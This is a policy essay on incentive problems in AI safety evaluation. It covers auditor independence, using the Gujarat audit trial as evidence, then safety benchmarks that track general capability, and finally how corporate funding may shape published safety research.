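Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years, for a total of $25 million. If a candid report has a 40% chance of losing the client, it reduces the IVO's expected revenue by $10 million.

Leniency costs it something only if someone finds out. An auditor guided by money will be honest when

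$$q L > c F$$

where $F$ is the future income from the client, $c$ the chance that candour loses it, $L$ what the auditor loses if the authorities catch a lenient report, and $q$ the chance that they do. Here $cF$ is $10 million. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000. With a 5% chance of such a fine, $qL$ is about $37,000. Even if the authorities caught every lenient report, the fine would be far too small. At a 5% chance of detection, it would have to be $200 million.

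Losing a licence is a much larger penalty. If the IVO has four clients of this size, it stands to lose $100 million, and a 10% chance of detection is enough to make dishonesty unprofitable. If the penalty comes ten years later and the IVO discounts the future by 10% a year, the chance has to be 26%. An IVO with only one client has $25 million to lose, so the chance has to be 40% even if the penalty is immediate.

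Large verifiers therefore have more reason to be honest, as long as the threat is credible. But if only three organisations can assess a frontier model, a government will hesitate to close one of them, so the largest verifiers may be the hardest to punish.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can change auditors' behaviour comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

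The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

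Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so differences in how well they were run can't explain the result. This makes the trial much stronger evidence than most of the research on ISO 14001. The auditors also became more accurate once honest reporting was in their interest, which shows that they already knew how to measure pollution. The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

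The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI, because an auditor that depends on a client's goodwill has a reason to bias its results in the client's favor, whatever it measures. The remedy is harder to copy. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney a few weeks later and compare both readings with a legal limit. But two evaluators who study a model for signs of deception may use different methods and honestly reach different conclusions, and the developer may have replaced the model before the second evaluator starts.

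The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. The researchers could see a clear pattern with 473 plants. Suppose a government tried the same experiment on six frontier developers, three in each group, and three failed their audits. Even if all three failures were in the group with assigned auditors, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. A trial on companies that deploy AI would be more informative because there are many more of them, but it would test simpler audits.

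Where the work is repeatable, a government could still re-check it by keeping a copy of the audited model and having a second team rerun a random part of the tests. It could also give auditors a model with a planted fault and count how many find it. This would measure skill as well as honesty, and skill is a bigger worry in AI than it was in Gujarat.

### Rewarding vigilance

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used evolutionary game theory to model the incentives in a regulatory market. In their model, companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Their main warning is that paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail badly.

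Suppose a thorough check costs a regulator $2 million more than a superficial one, and the bounty is $10 million. Developers learn which regulators are thorough and behave well when one of them is checking. The thorough regulator then catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses $2 million. The superficial regulator faces reckless developers but doesn't notice them, so it breaks even. Regulators copy the superficial one because it does better.

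Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators by default and withhold the money from those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same figures, the thorough regulator keeps $8 million after its costs. The superficial one gets $10 million unless the government discovers what it missed. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the superficial regulator earns $7 million on average, which is less than the thorough one keeps. At a 20% chance, the two earn the same.

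The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences is similar, because an IVO keeps its licence unless it missed a failure. The theoretical model also shows that the government cannot leave all the work to private bodies. It has to find at least some of the missed faults itself, so it needs its own experts and access to the AI models. The figures come from a made-up case and the theory is simplified, but the Gujarat regulator's experience is consistent with this, since re-checks were part of the reform that worked.

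### Choosing among the remedies

The proposed reforms act on different parts of the auditor's calculation.

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The client no longer pays the fee | Contributors may all prefer lenient auditors |
| Assigned auditors | The client can't replace a critical auditor | Few auditors have the skills |
| Re-checks | A lenient report is more likely to come to light | The government needs expertise and access |
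| Liability | A lenient report costs more | An auditor can't pay for a catastrophe |

Pooling the money does little to make auditors independent if developers still choose them. In the example above, a critical auditor would lose the $10 million whether the client paid directly or through a fund. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would avoid this by also choosing the assessors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments to contribute alongside companies, which would make the fund less dependent on the industry.

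Rotation is a weaker version of assignment. If an auditor has to leave after two more years, it has $10 million of future fees at stake instead of $25 million, and the expected cost of being candid falls from $10 million to $4 million. Koivula and Tlaie point out that companies listed in the UK already have to change auditors periodically. However, each new auditor must spend time learning how the developer works.

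Scholl objects that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. It would if every auditor got the same amount of work, but the government could assign more audits to those that did well on re-checks. An auditor that found eight out of ten planted faults might get twice as many audits as one that found four. Auditors would then compete to find faults, and developers would still have no say in who audited them.

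Liability can make developers want accurate audits, because a company that must pay for the harm its model causes would want to know about the danger beforehand. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clear laws on who is responsible. Making auditors liable as well would give them a reason to check more carefully, but, like insurers, they couldn't cover the cost of a catastrophe. A June draft of the federal bill instead gave IVOs a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A shield might attract more organisations to the work, but losing their licence would then be the main penalty for poor audits.

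In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and full control over what the groups publish. Several independent reports would serve as checks on one another, as long as the developer couldn't suppress the critical ones.

Assigning auditors and re-checking their work have the best evidence behind them, but neither California nor Illinois requires these measures. Illinois could add both fairly easily because its act already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law. The state could collect audit fees the same way, choose the auditors and pay a second team to repeat part of their work.

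## Benchmarks and publications: does the market shape what is studied?

A government that assigns auditors and re-checks their work still depends on researchers to devise the tests. Many of those researchers work for AI developers or receive funding from them, so commercial pressure could shape safety work long before anyone sells an audit.

A funder can shape what is studied by choosing which topics to pay for, favouring a measure of success that suits it, or holding back results it dislikes. If funding changes topics, researchers who win a grant should change subject more than similar researchers who narrowly missed one. If it shapes measures, developers should advertise tests on which their models score well more often than equally good tests on which they score poorly. If it affects publication, published results should be more favourable to the funder than the results of all the studies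 begun. Checking this last effect requires a list of studies made before anyone knew the results.

Hardly anyone has collected such evidence about AI. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier research on conference sponsors was mainly in medicine and public health, and consisted mostly of case studies and other qualitative work.

### One capability score from many tests

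The choice of measures is the best studied of the three. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability.

They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and the typical spread was 1, then combined the tests into one capability score per model:

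$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the test's weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread out the models' capability scores as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Tests whose scores rise and fall together get large weights. With only two such tests, each weight would be 0.71, and a model that was 1 above average on one test and 2 above on the other would have a capability score of 2.1. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests, because a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.

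Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ the number of models. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, $\rho$ is 0.90. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite ones −1.

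These were some of the results in 2024, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| What the test rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting attack prompts written by people | HarmBench with human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
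| Not repeating the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. These included preference tests, which fits the earlier dispute over whether RLHF made models safer or just more useful.

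A small change in scoring can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. People use the Brier score, for example, to judge whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is confident to exactly the right degree, and it scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90% of the time but always states 100% confidence scores better, at 0.10, because it makes fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured the error in confidence alone.

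### Good marketing, weak evidence

Developers try to make each model more capable than the last, because customers pay for capability. On a safety benchmark whose scores track capability, almost every new model will score as the developer's safest so far, even if nobody did extra safety work.

Suppose a safety score normally rises by six points for each unit of capability. A company's old model scores 62, and its new one, which is two units more capable, scores 75. The company can advertise a 13-point gain, but the increase in capability would normally account for 12 of those points, so only one might come from safety work. A competitor that gains five points without making its model more capable has better evidence of safety progress, even though the gain it can advertise is smaller.

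The 13-point gain may still matter to customers. A bank that wants fewer false answers doesn't care whether the improvement comes from safety research or a larger model. But the gain doesn't show that the company's safety research works, and the same increase in capability may have given the model more knowledge about weapons.

Ren and colleagues suggest three sources of safetywashing: companies want to look responsible, researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety. Only the first is clearly commercial, and a researcher applying to a charity faces much the same temptation as a company's publicist. The paper doesn't measure how common each one is. It shows that developers could use these benchmarks to mislead people, but it doesn't show that they choose them for that reason.

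Some newer evidence on what developers choose comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for its main analysis. One of the 48 was BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests.

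Desai and colleagues also checked which of their benchmarks appeared in 11 major model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. BBQ accuracy was the only bias test reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. One would expect this if developers preferred flattering tests. But xAI reported sycophancy and weapons knowledge for Grok 4.1, areas where more capable models had done worse in 2024. Developers may also reuse BBQ because it is free and familiar. Showing that they favour flattering tests would require knowing which tests they ran but did not report.

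### Do the correlations hold up?

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the findings online. One commenter pointed out that a correlation does not show the size of the gain. If the strongest model beats the weakest by 40 points on one benchmark and by one point on another, both benchmarks can have a correlation of 1, but only the first result is much use in an advertisement. adamk largely agreed.

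Another commenter raised the more serious problem that more capable models tend to be newer and may have received more safety training. A high correlation could therefore reflect real safety work. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could become positive without any change to the test. adamk accepted that the correlations don't show cause and may not last. On this view, they are a starting point for finding problems that won't disappear as models improve.

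Later studies support part of the original finding. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other kinds of safety test, though the average difference was only 0.04. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, the more capable models did worse. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked different models as best, and results were more alike among tests with the same scoring format than among tests of the same subject. Desai and colleagues warn that these results don't prove the tests are bad, because safety may have many separate parts.

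Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much depends on the choice of metric. One benchmark they examined, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main metric, $F_1$, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

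where $\pi$ is the share of records that really are unsafe. On R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69, more than five of the 21 real models. Another metric, balanced accuracy, would give it 0.5, the same as guessing.

The link with capability also varied by metric. Scores on MMLU, a common knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge but 0.16 with recognising harmless records. The correlation for harmless records had been 0.85 after the first nine models, before the sample grew to 20. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is not much larger, so their individual correlations are probably less certain than two decimal places suggest.

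Some safety benchmarks measure something largely separate from general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Even when the correlation is low, a score can reflect the filters around a model rather than the model itself. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. That result is useful to customers of the filtered service, but it doesn't show what the models would do without the filters.

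Some of these weaknesses can be explained without commercial pressure. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test a single exchange with a model, although many harms develop over longer use. Single exchanges are easy to write and grade, so a university with no commercial interests might choose them too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a European Commission review that lists misaligned incentives as one of nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking.

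### What companies and universities publish

The largest comparison of topics is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and used the language model to sort these into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

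By this count, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't neglecting it overall. They increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Their attention to bias and other problems of models in use declined, leaving most work on bias to the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for areas they considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The gap is small, but the mix of topics differed more:

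| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 |

Relative to their total output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation, but twice as much on false answers and coding errors. This fits the idea that companies study what their customers care about, since customers notice a wrong answer quickly, while misinformation mostly harms other people. However, the numbers are small and the search was crude. For example, papers were counted as medical if they mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, and only about a quarter of these papers were about safety.

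The growth in alignment research is harder to interpret because this study's alignment category includes both work on making models more helpful, such as getting chatbots to follow instructions, and work on models that deceive people or seek power. The growth could therefore reflect more product work, more work on catastrophic risk, or both. It doesn't show whether the market is drawing researchers away from studying rare disasters, as critics of the market expect.

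An earlier, narrower count, Delaney and Guest's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It listed three areas as neglected: risks from AI systems interacting with each other, systems with formal proofs of safety, and models that researchers deliberately give faults in order to study them. None had an obvious buyer at the time, but they were also fairly new, which could by itself explain the lack of papers.

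*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a newer and rougher count, used a language model to classify titles from the same three companies. It found that safety's share rose slightly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, and it suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started publishing more. If a company publishes ten safety posts every year while its other posts rise from five to 20, safety's share falls from 67% to 33% with no cut in safety work. OpenAI's sample was only 59 posts in ten years, so one or two posts could change a year's result considerably.

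### Developers' own grants

Companies also pay for research by outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic announced $5 million for studies of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees also receive model access and technical help. They must produce evaluations that any developer can use, and Anthropic says they will work fully independently.

This money goes to a neglected topic. Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and no company or university papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. A funder with an obvious commercial interest can therefore widen the range of research. The funder may also want to avoid the kind of lawsuit that Character.AI has faced over teenagers who formed relationships with its chatbots.

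Anthropic still picks the topic and the winners, and it has published guidance on what makes a good evaluation, including that tests should penalise a model for being too cautious as well as for causing harm. This suits Anthropic because needless refusals annoy customers, but it is also good measurement, because a test that counted only harm would reward a model that refused everything. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

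The larger restriction is that the programme funds only evaluations. A researcher might learn more about wellbeing by following lonely chatbot users for a year and comparing them with people who don't use chatbots, but would have to turn the study into a test to qualify. Anthropic planned to invite full proposals by early October, so nobody can yet say whether grantees will publish results that embarrass the company.

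Other funders have preferences too. The British government pays for new ways of checking AI, which regulators need, and METR's donors back an evaluator concerned with catastrophic risk. Strauss and colleagues received funding from three foundations and work for a project on AI disclosure, and they recommend more disclosure. None of this shows bias, but replacing company money with other funding would change the pressures on researchers without removing them.

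Researchers funded by AI companies sometimes still criticize methods those companies use. Desai and colleagues questioned a bias measure that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on, and their acknowledgements list support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as well as public agencies and foundations. With so many funders, it is hard to attribute the paper's choice of topic to any one of them.

Public funders have less to spend on AI research than large technology companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. Company funding may also bring research more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that other researchers cite papers with such funding more often, though this may be because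 companies choose to fund people who were already prominent.

### Other explanations

Topics might have shifted because the models changed. Once chatbots could follow complicated instructions, everyone had more reason to study whether they followed the right ones. But universities saw the same change, so they provide a comparison:

$$\Delta = (C_1 - C_0) - (U_1 - U_0)$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are a topic's share of company research before and after the change, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ its share at universities. If bias fell from 20% to 8% of company safety papers and from 20% to 15% at universities, $\Delta$ would be −7 percentage points, the part of the fall that was specific to companies. Strauss and colleagues chart the changes over time but don't make this calculation. Even if they did, it would probably understate the market's effect, because companies also fund and hire academics.

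*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data researchers need to study their products. This could also explain why universities publish little on AI in everyday use, but not why companies, which have the data, devote an even smaller share of their papers to the high-risk areas. Companies may study these problems privately and keep the results, since a paper about harm to users could help someone sue.

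Researchers may also have brought their existing interests to the companies that hired them. Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift partly to commerce and partly to the influence of people worried about existential risk, many of whom joined AI companies. Lee Sharkey, for example, continued his Apollo research at Goodfire. A study could follow a few hundred researchers as they change employers. If most kept their topics, hiring would explain much of the difference between companies and universities, whereas widespread changes of topic within a year or two would make the employer the more likely cause. But even if most kept their topics, the market could still have an influence, because companies choose whom to hire.

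Withheld results are the hardest to study. Suppose a company investigates ten possible harms and finds that five are real. If it publishes the five reassuring results and only one of the worrying ones, readers will think that one harm in six is real. Strauss and colleagues report a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024 and cite press reports that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons. But the same data show notable falls at Microsoft and three universities, which had no obvious reason to start hiding papers that year. The best evidence that companies suppress bad results comes from New York's hiring audits, where auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

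The evidence so far shows that companies and universities publish different things and that some popular safety measures reward capability, but not that money caused either. Anthropic could test part of this with its own grant programme. If it had 40 proposals of similar quality and money for 20, it could choose the winners by lottery and compare what both groups publish over the next three years. The comparison would show whether the grants changed what people studied and whether the winners became less critical of Anthropic, though with 40 projects it could detect only a large effect.
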